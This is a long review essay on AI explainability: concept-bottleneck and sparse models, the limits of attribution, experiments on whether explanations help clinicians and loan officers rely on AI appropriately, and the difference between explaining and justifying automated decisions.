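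The researchers then trained the model to respond to such injections. Another language model rated the results on a scale from 0 to 2. Its average rating for how clearly the concept appeared rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and its rating for the writing rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Before this training, describing the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for the writing. The training made injections better at controlling the output, but a response the researchers trained into the model is weak evidence that the model used the concept this way without an injection.

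### A trained meaning of "absent"

Attribution methods have to represent a missing input somehow, and using a black square or an empty file can distort their results. Steerling-8B is trained to predict a random share of the words in a text, each replaced by a special marker called a mask. It has therefore learned to treat a mask as a word it has no information about.

This lets us mask a word and compare the outputs without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. But Madsen and colleagues compute their attributions with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline. That method takes gradients at blends of the mask and the word, which the model doesn't see in training. Replacing the word outright with the mask would fit their validity condition better.

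Training with masks makes masked inputs familiar to a model, but it can also teach the model to infer a masked entry from the others. The attributions then reflect what the model can infer as well as what it uses, which not everyone would want. Suppose again that everyone in the records has either two accounts and no missed payments or six accounts and one missed payment. The model can learn that six accounts go with a missed payment. If we mask only our applicant's missed payment, the model infers it from her accounts, and if we mask only her accounts, it infers them from the missed payment. The score stays at −2 either way, so both entries receive an attribution of zero.

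### Where the concepts come from

To train the concept module, Guide Labs needed texts labelled with concepts, and nobody had a large enough collection. It built one with a system called Atlas:

1. A program split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages.
2. Mistral Small 3.1, a language model from the company Mistral, described each passage with tags, which came to about 14 million different ones.
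3. The program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that didn't hold together.
4. Mistral's model named the remaining clusters, and the program merged near-duplicates.

The final library has 33,732 labels. Nearly all are topics, but about 80 describe tone, 38 cover references to demographic groups and 8 relate to AI alignment. A smaller network then labelled the training data, around 11 billion passages, marking which concepts each passage contains but not which words express them.

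A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so the researchers had people check the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only a list of words unusually common in its passages. They recognised a concept in 55% of responses, were unsure in 27% and found the words incoherent in 17%. In a second round, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for names of related but different concepts.

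These results suggest that the system is good at naming word lists. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that each label is right, and 34 concepts are only about a thousandth of the library. More importantly, the annotators judged words from the labelled texts, not what Steerling-8B's own concept variables contain. To check those variables, the researchers asked the same Mistral model that had written the labels to rate how well each label matches the words its concept makes more likely. The average rating for the basic version of Steerling-8B was 3.77 out of 5.

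Leakage is another concern. To discourage it, the researchers at first replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training. They gradually phased this out because labels aren't available when the model is in use. By the end, the model was learning to produce its output from predicted concepts, which makes leakage possible. The researchers also penalised overlap between named and unlabelled concepts, but their measure of it rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when they trained the model to follow instructions. None of their four measures of interpretability directly tests whether one named concept carries information about another.

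### What interpretability costs

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the performance penalty from these constraints grows as models get larger. They trained ordinary language models and models that fill in masked words, each with and without the concept module, in sizes from 10 million to 5 billion parameters. For each kind, they estimated how the lowest achievable error falls as computation increases. They conclude that the module imposes a small, fixed penalty, and that their measures of interpretability improve with scale.

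The evidence for this is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper cites three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets it lists for models with concepts run from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 31. The budgets for models without concepts stop at 10²⁰, so the two ranges overlap by only a factor of ten. Within these ranges, the error fell faster for the models with concepts as computation increased. Madsen and colleagues think this is probably an artefact, because the concept library takes up about 89% of the smallest models and makes them perform worse, whereas it takes up only 4% of Steerling-8B.

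Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest budget in these experiments. Its error was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 the researchers had predicted from the small models. An identical model without concepts would have shown directly how much the concepts increase the error, but the published comparison at this size is with other developers' models, all small and well behind today's best. The averages below are percentages.

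| Model | Basic version, seven tests | Instruction-following version, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models used between two and sixteen times as much computation as Steerling-8B. Its basic version scores about 11% below their average, and the instruction-following version, which people would use to answer questions, scores about 26% below. Part of the gap surely comes from the difference in computation, and part from mistakes unrelated to interpretability. Madsen and colleagues found that they had hidden too many words late in training and included too little mathematics and code. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap is due to interpretability.

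All these figures come from Guide Labs, the company that sells the approach. *Steerling-8B* (2026), its February announcement of the model, already claimed performance "within range" of models trained on two to seven times more data. The company has released the model, so outsiders can test it, but there don't seem to be any published independent evaluations yet.

### Similar and influential training data

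Steerling-8B also comes with a tool that lists passages from its training data for each part of an answer. Guide Labs calls this training-data attribution, but the tool finds passages that resemble the answer without showing that they caused it. A small network converts Steerling-8B's activations into the format of another model's representations, and a program then finds the closest of the 11 billion stored passages. This doesn't meet Madsen and colleagues' requirement that similarity be measured using the representations of the model being explained.

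Influence functions try to answer the causal question of how an output would have differed if a particular example had been missing from the training data. One could find out by training the model again without the example, but nobody could afford to do this for billions of examples. Koh and Liang's method estimates the result from the trained model:

change in output ≈ (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹∇L.

Here n is the number of training examples, ∇L measures how the error on the example changes with each parameter, and ∇f measures the same for the output. H contains the second derivatives of the average training error, which describe how sharply the error curves around the trained parameters. Multiplying ∇L by the inverse of H estimates how far the parameters would move without the example, and multiplying by ∇f converts this movement into a change in the output.

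For a model with 8 billion parameters, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers must approximate it. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that the estimates can be unreliable for neural networks, and don't claim to measure influence.

A training record can closely resemble an applicant's file and still have little influence on the model's decision about her. If a lender's records include a thousand customers with files identical to our applicant's, removing one of them would barely change the model. Removing a single record that someone mistyped as having 600 accounts might change it a lot, though that record looks nothing like hers. Someone who tried to trace the decision by searching for similar records would find the thousand customers and miss the typing error.

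### Networks with few connections

Another approach makes the network's wiring simple enough to follow, without specifying which concepts the network should use. In the loan model, for example, three of the six possible connections from the two inputs to the three units have a weight of zero, so each unit responds to only one input.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, applies this idea to language models by forcing most weights to zero during training. For a set of simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of each network, or circuit, that could still do the task. Circuits in sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar error on the training task. The models needed these circuits, since deleting only the circuit severely impaired performance.

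*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. A weight can still belong to several circuits and do something different in each.

The two approaches have different drawbacks. Guide Labs had to label over a trillion words and parts of words, and most of its network remains opaque. Sparse models need no labels and expose more of the computation, but someone still has to work out what each circuit does, and removing most connections limits what a network of a given size can learn. Researchers have so far demonstrated the sparse approach mainly on small models and simple tasks. Gao and colleagues also train sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between the sparse model's activations and those of an existing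 ordinary model. If this works well, the sparse model could help explain a more capable one, but researchers would again need to check the explanations against the model they describe.

### Concepts that should not count

Suppose a lender asks its staff to mark past applicants as "responsible" or "irresponsible" and trains a bottleneck model on their judgements. The model could meet all five conditions. The concept would be part of the computation, changing it would have the predicted effect, and "what our staff would call irresponsible" would describe it accurately. The lender could truthfully tell our applicant that this concept lowered her score by three points.

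She would then know what to object to, which she could not learn from most attributions. But none of the conditions concerns whether the staff judged people fairly, or whether their opinion of someone's character should affect a loan. The loan formula satisfies Rudin's demand completely, but it doesn't address these questions either.

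## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Often a model only makes a recommendation, and a loan officer or a doctor makes the decision. Explaining the recommendation is meant to help that person notice when the reasons behind it are bad and overrule it. Even an explanation that describes the model accurately can fail to help, for example because the doctor misreads it or is too busy to check it. Researchers therefore have to test explanations on the people who use them.

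### Appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure people's reliance on a model's advice. Reliance is appropriate if a person can tell correct advice from incorrect and acts accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

Suppose a model predicts whether each of 100 loan applicants will repay, and 80 of its predictions are right. The table compares what happens if a loan officer sees only the predictions, if she also sees explanations, and if she follows every prediction.

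| | Right advice followed, of 80 | Wrong advice followed, of 20 | Agreement with the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 70 | 10 | 80% | 80 |
| With explanations | 76 | 16 | 92% | 80 |
| Always follows | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |

The explanations make her agree with the model much more often, but she makes just as many mistakes. If the model is right in a share p of cases, and she follows a share r of its right advice and a share w of its wrong advice, the share of her yes-or-no decisions that are correct is

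p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w).

Agreement is therefore a poor measure of success, because it rises with both r and w, while accuracy rises with r and falls with w. To do better than the model alone, she has to overrule more wrong recommendations than right ones. Agreement also includes cases in which she would have made the same decision without advice. To identify these cases, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide both before and after seeing the advice.

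Asking people how much they trust a model doesn't help much either. Someone may have to use a model she distrusts, or trust one only because it tends to agree with her. Lower trust can even be a good sign. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, mentions studies in which clinicians trusted a model less after seeing explanations for its incorrect advice.

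People can also have an illusion of understanding, believing they understand something better than they do. A fluent explanation may give a loan officer this illusion without helping her predict when the model will be wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when it explains its answers.

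### Radiologists with step-by-step explanations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report some of the most favourable recent evidence in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without a model. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, including its mistakes. One of these groups saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, and the third saw a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

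The radiologists who saw step-by-step arguments were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the second difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true benefit could be very small. Some of that benefit probably came from better advice, because prompting GPT-4 to reason in steps also changed its diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with this prompt and in 15 without it, so a radiologist who always accepted its diagnosis would have gained five points from the

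better diagnoses alone.

Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this in two ways. In a statistical model that accounted for whether the advice was correct, the step-by-step arguments still did better. But when they kept only the cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong, the arguments had no significant effect. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases in which GPT-4's advice made the most difference.

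They think the arguments helped because radiologists could recognise GPT-4's errors. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the group that saw five diagnoses, it uses the first on the list.

| GPT-4's advice | Little or no explanation | Five diagnoses | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
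| Diagnosis and explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

In the last row, the step-by-step arguments did much better than the lists, but no better than a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Their clearest advantage over such a diagnosis is in the middle row, where the radiologists followed a correct diagnosis even though the reasons given for it were wrong. This suggests that they weren't checking the reasons. However, GPT-4's step-by-step diagnoses were wrong in only four cases, so the figures in the last row could easily have been different with other patients.

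The radiologists found the formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed. GPT-4 alone did better than any of the groups.

### More reliance on wrong advice too

Marusich and colleagues found no improvement in people's accuracy from explanations. They had 320 people judge from a short table of facts whether someone's income was above a threshold, or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a language model with an accuracy of about 67–76% on these tasks. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether the answer was correct.

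People followed the model more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw none, but their accuracy did not change measurably. In a further analysis, the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which may explain why accuracy did not improve. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance any further, but people took longer to decide with them.

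*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with difficult factual questions. The 308 participants saw answers from a fictional language model, with or without supporting details. The details made people rely more on the answers, whether they were right or wrong.

Even without an explanation, wrong advice can influence experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Explanations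 meant to prevent over-reliance have to counteract this influence.

### A model that diagnosed pneumonia from age

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants judged from symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail.

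The clinicians judged two cases without a model and then six with one. The model was reasonably accurate in three of the six, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas on the X-ray that had influenced the model most.

| Advice | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
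|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | not applicable |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did about two points better than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped a little. But even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up for the 11.3 points that clinicians lost by seeing the biased advice.

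The heatmaps failed to help even though they showed that something was wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces one that highlights areas outside the lungs, on features that indicate age, such as bone density. To benefit from it, a clinician has to know what the colours mean, realise that the model is looking at bones, and conclude that it may be judging the patient's age. Many had little reason to suspect this, because two thirds of them did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. A sentence such as "this model gives everyone over 80 a high risk of pneumonia" might have worked better, but the experiment tested only heatmaps.

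Heatmaps may not add much to a good model's advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The increase from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant.

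### What the pooled results show

The result of a single experiment depends heavily on the task and the model, so it is useful to pool many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experimental studies. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

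A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test the AI alone.

People also gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This doesn't show that explanations help people spot errors. If the AI is better than they are, people will do better by following it more often, and explanations seem to make them do that. Vaccaro and colleagues also call this part of their analysis exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

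Experiments that compare advice with and without explanations are more informative, and their results are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* identified 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found worse performance.

A study in which the model is always right can't show whether explanations protect people from bad advice, because anything that makes people agree with the model also makes them more accurate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an improvement, but it used only cases in which the advice was correct, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

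### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

An explanation is most likely to help if checking it takes less effort than doing the task without it. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 is tedious by hand, but if a model gives 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms the answer. But a doctor who is shown a heatmap highlighting the lungs still has to read the X-ray, because a model can use the right part of the image and reach the wrong diagnosis.

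A loan officer can't check today whether an applicant will repay over the next five years. But if the explanation for a refusal is that the applicant has six open accounts, she can count the accounts in the bank statements, and would catch the error if the network had counted three closed accounts as open.

Kim and colleagues' experiment supports the idea that easy checks help. They varied whether answers came with clickable sources, as well as whether they came with supporting details. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the details increased reliance on right answers more. People also relied less on wrong answers when the details contradicted themselves. A reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the answer, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one.

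Easy checks help only if people make them. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on source links, and suggest that people often judge an explanation by how fluent or expert it sounds instead of thinking it through.

An explanation can support a check like this without being faithful. Kim and colleagues define an explanation as details that support the answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it. If a reliable source confirms the answer, it doesn't matter that the model never used that source. But someone who wants to know whether a model uses age to diagnose pneumonia needs a faithful explanation.

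Explanations can also make people reconsider their own judgement. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training read radiology reports. Some of them first gave a wrong answer, and the explanation of an AI prediction that was also wrong led them to the right one. Perhaps the explanation drew their attention to something they had missed.

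### Finding shortcuts during development

A shortcut is a pattern that helps a model on its training data but has little to do with the task. For example, Jenna Wiens, one of Jabbour's co-authors, points out that if heart failure is underdiagnosed in women in the training data, a model could learn to associate being female with a lower risk.

Attributions can point to such a shortcut, as when Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that the name "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer. Developers can use such a clue much better than clinicians can, because they can look at hundreds of explanations together, change the input and rerun the model, or search the training data for the cause. If heatmaps suggested that a pneumonia model was responding to bones, its developers could compare its predictions for older and younger patients without pneumonia. A large difference would be good evidence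 that the model relied on age, and they could then retrain it on data in which age and pneumonia were less closely related.

They do need to make the comparison, because a heatmap may highlight something merely for being conspicuous, as the watermark experiment suggested. A developer who follows a false lead loses some time, but a clinician with a patient in front of her usually has neither the time nor the access to investigate it.

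### What people subject to decisions want

Most experiments test people who use a model's advice, not those whom the decision affects. Langer and Valera, in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People’s Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, asked 138 people to imagine that AI systems at five banks had refused them a home loan. About half had applied for a bank loan before. Each person read five letters in random order:

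- One gave no reason.
- One blamed an insufficient bank balance.
- One blamed an insufficient monthly income.
- One advised that raising their income by 10% would improve their chances.
- One advised that asking for 10% less money would improve their chances.

The participants rated the bank and the fairness of its decision on scales from 1 to 5. Any explanation improved the ratings, but advice improved them more than a reason alone, which fits the idea that people want recourse. The average ratings of the bank and of fairness still remained below the midpoint of 3.

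People don't always prefer advice that is easier to follow. Participants found it easier to act on the suggestion to borrow less than the one to earn more, but they didn't think that advice was fairer, and it made the bank less attractive to them. Perhaps this is because someone who has already found a house can't buy it with a loan that is 10% smaller.

Earlier studies that Langer and Valera discuss also suggest that people value advice they can act on. Binns and colleagues found that people reacted worse to explanations citing similar cases than to explanations stating what would have changed the decision, and some participants said they could do more with the second kind. In a study by Singh and colleagues, people playing loan officers preferred to give applicants actionable advice, but some found it impolite to tell applicants to change jobs to earn more. In other studies, explanations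 had no effect on people's reactions or made them worse.

These studies measure people's reactions, and a false explanation could produce the same reactions. Langer and Valera's letters did not come from real models, so the participants could not know whether the advice would work. Our applicant might be pleased to read that closing one of her six accounts would improve her chances. But her score would only rise from −2 to −1, and the lender would refuse her again.

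Mansi and Riedl (2023), in *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, argue that researchers should judge explanations by what people can do in response, including asking others for help or no longer using the system. They found that the literature extensively covers how models reach individual decisions, but at most two of the papers they surveyed mentioned explanations of who is responsible for a model. An applicant who thinks the lender's rule is wrong would need to know whom to complain to, which she can't learn from advice about closing accounts.

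## Explaining a decision and justifying it

The lender can tell our applicant that she would have got the loan with three fewer accounts. She then knows what to do, but not why the number of accounts should count at all, who else the rule turns away, or who chose it and why. To answer those questions, the lender would have to justify the rule.

Tajouri and colleagues distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it by what each is meant to achieve. An explanation reports what happened when the decision was made, and succeeds if the recipient understands it. A justification gives reasons why the decision is legitimate, and succeeds if the recipient can accept those reasons even though she dislikes the result. In their example, a bank explains a refusal by saying that the applicant's income is too low to cover the instalments safely. It justifies the refusal by adding that the threshold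 protects people from debts they can't afford, that it is based on statistics and regulation, and that people just below it can get a different product or a second assessment.

A lender can explain a decision without being able to justify it, and the reverse is also possible. Our lender's formula explains the refusal completely but doesn't justify it. Another lender might refuse a man using a network that nobody can explain, and still have an excellent reason to refuse him because he has just gambled away his savings.

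### Rules that are too complex and rules that seem strange

Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that complaints about machine learning often confuse two problems. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that people can't work through them. It is nonintuitive if people can see the rule but can't think of a sensible reason for it. Simplifying a model may solve the first problem but not the second.

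They list four properties that make a model easier to follow: its effects are linear, each input always moves the output in the same direction, the output never jumps, and there are few inputs. The loan model lacks most of these, but it has only two inputs and is easy to work out, so it is not inscrutable.

A lender's formula that uses an applicant's number of accounts doesn't seem strange, because one can easily imagine that a person with many accounts is living on credit. Now suppose the lender instead used the number of letters in the applicant's street name, and this predicted repayment equally well. The formula would be just as easy to calculate, but nobody could say why people on streets with long names should be worse at repaying loans.

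Some critics would solve this by allowing only rules based on causes rather than correlations. Selbst and Barocas reply that causes can be just as strange. What someone does may depend on her mood, sleep and breakfast, and a careful experiment could show this without making these factors any easier to accept as grounds for a decision.

### Intuition as a hidden step

Selbst and Barocas also distinguish two uses of explanations. An explanation can help people act by telling them how to get a different result, or it can help them evaluate a decision by showing them its grounds, which they can then argue about. They value the first use but consider it limited, because it takes the rules as given and teaches people to work within them. Like Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, they also object that such advice shifts responsibility for a bad outcome onto the people affected.

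Explaining a decision isn't enough to evaluate it. Telling an applicant that their last four accounts lowered their score by four points describes the decision, but doesn't show whether the lender was right to deduct those points. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually move from explanation to judgment by intuition, without noticing.

Selbst and Barocas give the example of a model, studied by Caruana and colleagues, that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can tell that something is wrong. The pattern was real, but it arose because asthma patients watch their breathing and come to hospital early, where doctors treat them quickly because they are at high risk. In another example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a network that distinguished wolves from huskies, and found that it relied on snow in the background.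 Snow is obviously not part of a wolf, and it is easy to guess that photographs of wolves often contain it. Selbst and Barocas say that while writing their article they disagreed about which animal the snow went with. They suspect that the explanation would have been equally convincing if the snow had appeared with huskies instead.

In both cases, seeing the rule was enough to judge it. If the pneumonia model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma, even a specialist might not have known whether the connection was real or an accident of the data. Machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that people wouldn't have guessed, so intuition tends to fail where these models are most useful.

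Some legal scholars would prohibit certain strange rules unless they can be explained. Kim discusses a finding that employees who had installed a web browser of their own choice stayed longer in their jobs. If an employer can't say why a rule based on such a finding works, and the rule disadvantages a protected group, she thinks it should be illegal. Selbst and Barocas object that some unknown trait may explain both the choice of browser and the longer service, in which case the rule is sound even though it seems odd.

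A rule can also be too easy to believe. In the loan example, it sounds right that people with many accounts are living on credit, so the lender may never check whether it's true. Suppose that banks in one district merged, and the credit files there still list each customer's old account as open. People in that district would then seem to have too many accounts, and the lender would refuse more of them because of outdated records.

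### Documenting the choices behind a model

Since a model's formula doesn't show why its rules are what they are, Selbst and Barocas want developers to document the process that produced it. For credit scoring, they think such a record should cover the following:

- What the lender wanted, since it may be trying to minimise defaults, maximise profit or reach people whom other lenders overlook. This affects what the model predicts, for example the chance of default or the expected profit per applicant.
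- What limited the developers, such as the cost of collecting more data, a shortage of skilled staff or pressure from competitors.
- How the lender uses the output. One lender may automatically refuse everyone with a predicted chance of default above 50%, while a credit union has an employee review everyone between 40% and 60%.

We can sometimes settle whether a decision is morally justified without knowing how the model works. For example, a predatory lender could use accurate predictions of default to find vulnerable people and charge them as much as possible, which would be wrong however the model made those predictions.

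For our applicant, the record might show that the developers wanted to know how much people owed, but counted accounts because debt figures cost more to buy. She could then object that she owes nothing on three of her accounts. She couldn't have made this objection from the formula alone, because it doesn't show that the number of accounts stands in for debt.

Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender whose model uses social media data and refuses black applicants more often than white ones. When someone asks the lead engineer why the data should matter, she can only answer that they predict repayment. If the law required an intuitive connection between the data and repayment, the lender would lose. But her team might have tested the model with and without the data, and recorded that including them made the racial difference smaller. Banning the data because nobody can explain why they predict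 repayment would then harm the people the ban was meant to protect.

This is a good argument against relying on intuition alone, but a record has limits too. The test shows why the engineer kept the data but doesn't explain why social media posts predict repayment. The lender also writes the record and can list only the alternatives it thought of. Selbst and Barocas suggest that companies could publish such records before using a model, as governments do with environmental impact statements, or keep them private until a court asks for them. Publishing seems better for catching omissions, because outsiders could point to alternatives the developers missed, but it would also give companies more reason to leave out embarrassing details. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will remain both strange and hard to judge even with good records.

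### An argument for trusting models that nobody can explain

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) made three criticisms of the usual post hoc methods. The explanations often can't guide people's actions, don't reveal the actual reasons for a decision, and can't support blame or praise, which normally depend on knowing why someone acted. The first criticism is the easiest to answer. It applies to attributions, which people can't safely read as advice, but our applicant can learn what to do from a counterfactual limited to changes she can make.

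Babic and Cohen recommended simple, interpretable models where suitable, and accepted that they may be less accurate. For images, text and other complex data, a simple substitute may not exist. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) propose in *Justifiability and AI* asking for a justification instead of an explanation in such cases.

In the philosophy of action, a motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts, and a normative reason is one that counts in favour of the act. In one example, John gives blood because he wants to know whether he has an infectious disease and the blood service will test him for it. This motivating reason explains what he did. But he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting patients at risk, so on balance the normative reasons are against giving blood.

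Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. To explain a decision, one has to give the motivating reasons, the ones that actually led to it.
2. Post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP promise motivating reasons for an opaque model's decisions but can't supply them.
3. To justify a decision, one needs only normative reasons.
4. People can find normative reasons by moral reasoning about a decision and its effects, without knowing how the model reached it.
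5. People can reasonably trust something that they don't understand.
6. Therefore, people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

They use "justifiable" to mean that there is a sufficiently acceptable ethical case for how people's use of the model distributes expected benefits and harms. In one of their examples, a hospital uses an opaque model to decide who gets a scarce organ. They say that what matters is whether the resulting distribution of organs is morally satisfactory, and explaining how the model works wouldn't settle that.

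The example of paracetamol supports step 5. Scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain, but people have trusted it for decades because of clinical trials and because they believe regulators care about patients' safety. Babic and colleagues add that understanding isn't enough for trust either. They imagine a simple, open and otherwise fair procedure for allocating organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this procedure would trust it less.

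### Motives and causes

A network has no motives, so if we took step 1 literally, nobody could explain any network's output. Babic and colleagues can't mean this, because they accept that simple models are understandable. We can more charitably take "motivating reasons" to mean whatever actually produced the output. Step 1 is then plausible, but step 2 becomes too strong.

Babic and colleagues correctly object that LIME's linear model for one applicant wouldn't fit another, but a local explanation needn't apply to everyone, and a counterfactual can be exactly true of a model. Interventions inside a network, such as swapping "spider" for "ant", can also give good evidence of an actual cause. Babic and colleagues give only one sentence to attempts to reveal a system's inner workings, which they dismiss as misleading. The evidence supports the weaker claim that post hoc methods rarely give a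 complete account, and that the accounts LIME and SHAP give vary with their settings. That is enough to show, as Babic and colleagues intend, that we often have to manage without a full explanation.

They also argue that people don't normally want explanations of mechanisms. If a child throws a stone at a window and the parent asks why, she wants to know why he thought it was acceptable, not how he bent down and moved his arm. But the child could also answer that he was aiming at a wasp, or that he was angry with his sister. These answers give his motive, rather than a mechanism or a good reason for breaking a window. A parent would care about the motive because it affects how much she should blame him.

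Babic and Cohen's third charge depends on the same point. The newer paper answers that the people responsible for an unjustified decision are to blame for it. That seems right, since there is little point in blaming a formula. But how much blame they deserve depends on what they knew and wanted, for instance whether they chose to count accounts because doing so would exclude immigrants. Documentation is more useful for finding this out than any analysis of the network.

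### When the reasons are about the process

The argument is most vulnerable at step 4, where one could object that we can't tell whether good reasons apply to a decision without knowing what the model relied on.

Babic and colleagues would answer with an analogy. When an American appeals court reviews a trial judge's decision, it asks whether the reasons in her written opinion are sound. It doesn't try to find out her real motives, even if it suspects that she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor. Babic and colleagues allow an exception if someone shows that she took a bribe.

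The analogy with a trial judge supports the argument less than it seems to. A judge gives her own reasons, and people can hold her to them in later cases. Because an opaque model produces no reasons, the hospital or lender using it has to supply them afterwards. Making an exception for bribery also means accepting that good reasons on paper don't always justify a decision.

Babic and colleagues' own discussion of organ allocation shows when the objection succeeds. They imagine a kidney queue with 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and 50 black patients in their twenties, all in good health. An algorithm puts every white patient ahead of every black patient, and Tom, who is black, is number 57. They find this hard to justify, but they consider the possible defence that the order came from a random draw that treated everyone alike.

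That defence works only if there was a random draw. "We drew lots" is a normative reason, but it is also a claim about how the decision was made, so someone has to know the process to know whether the reason applies. Here the outcome is strong evidence against a fair draw, which would put all 50 white patients first only about once in 10²⁹ attempts. A less extreme queue would leave open whether there was a random draw.

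The same is true of rules about what may influence a decision. Babic and colleagues suggest that we may want Tom's race never to affect the calculation, whatever the consequences. To know whether a model meets this rule, we have to know something about what information it uses. Leaving race out of the data isn't enough, since a network can infer ethnicity from an address.

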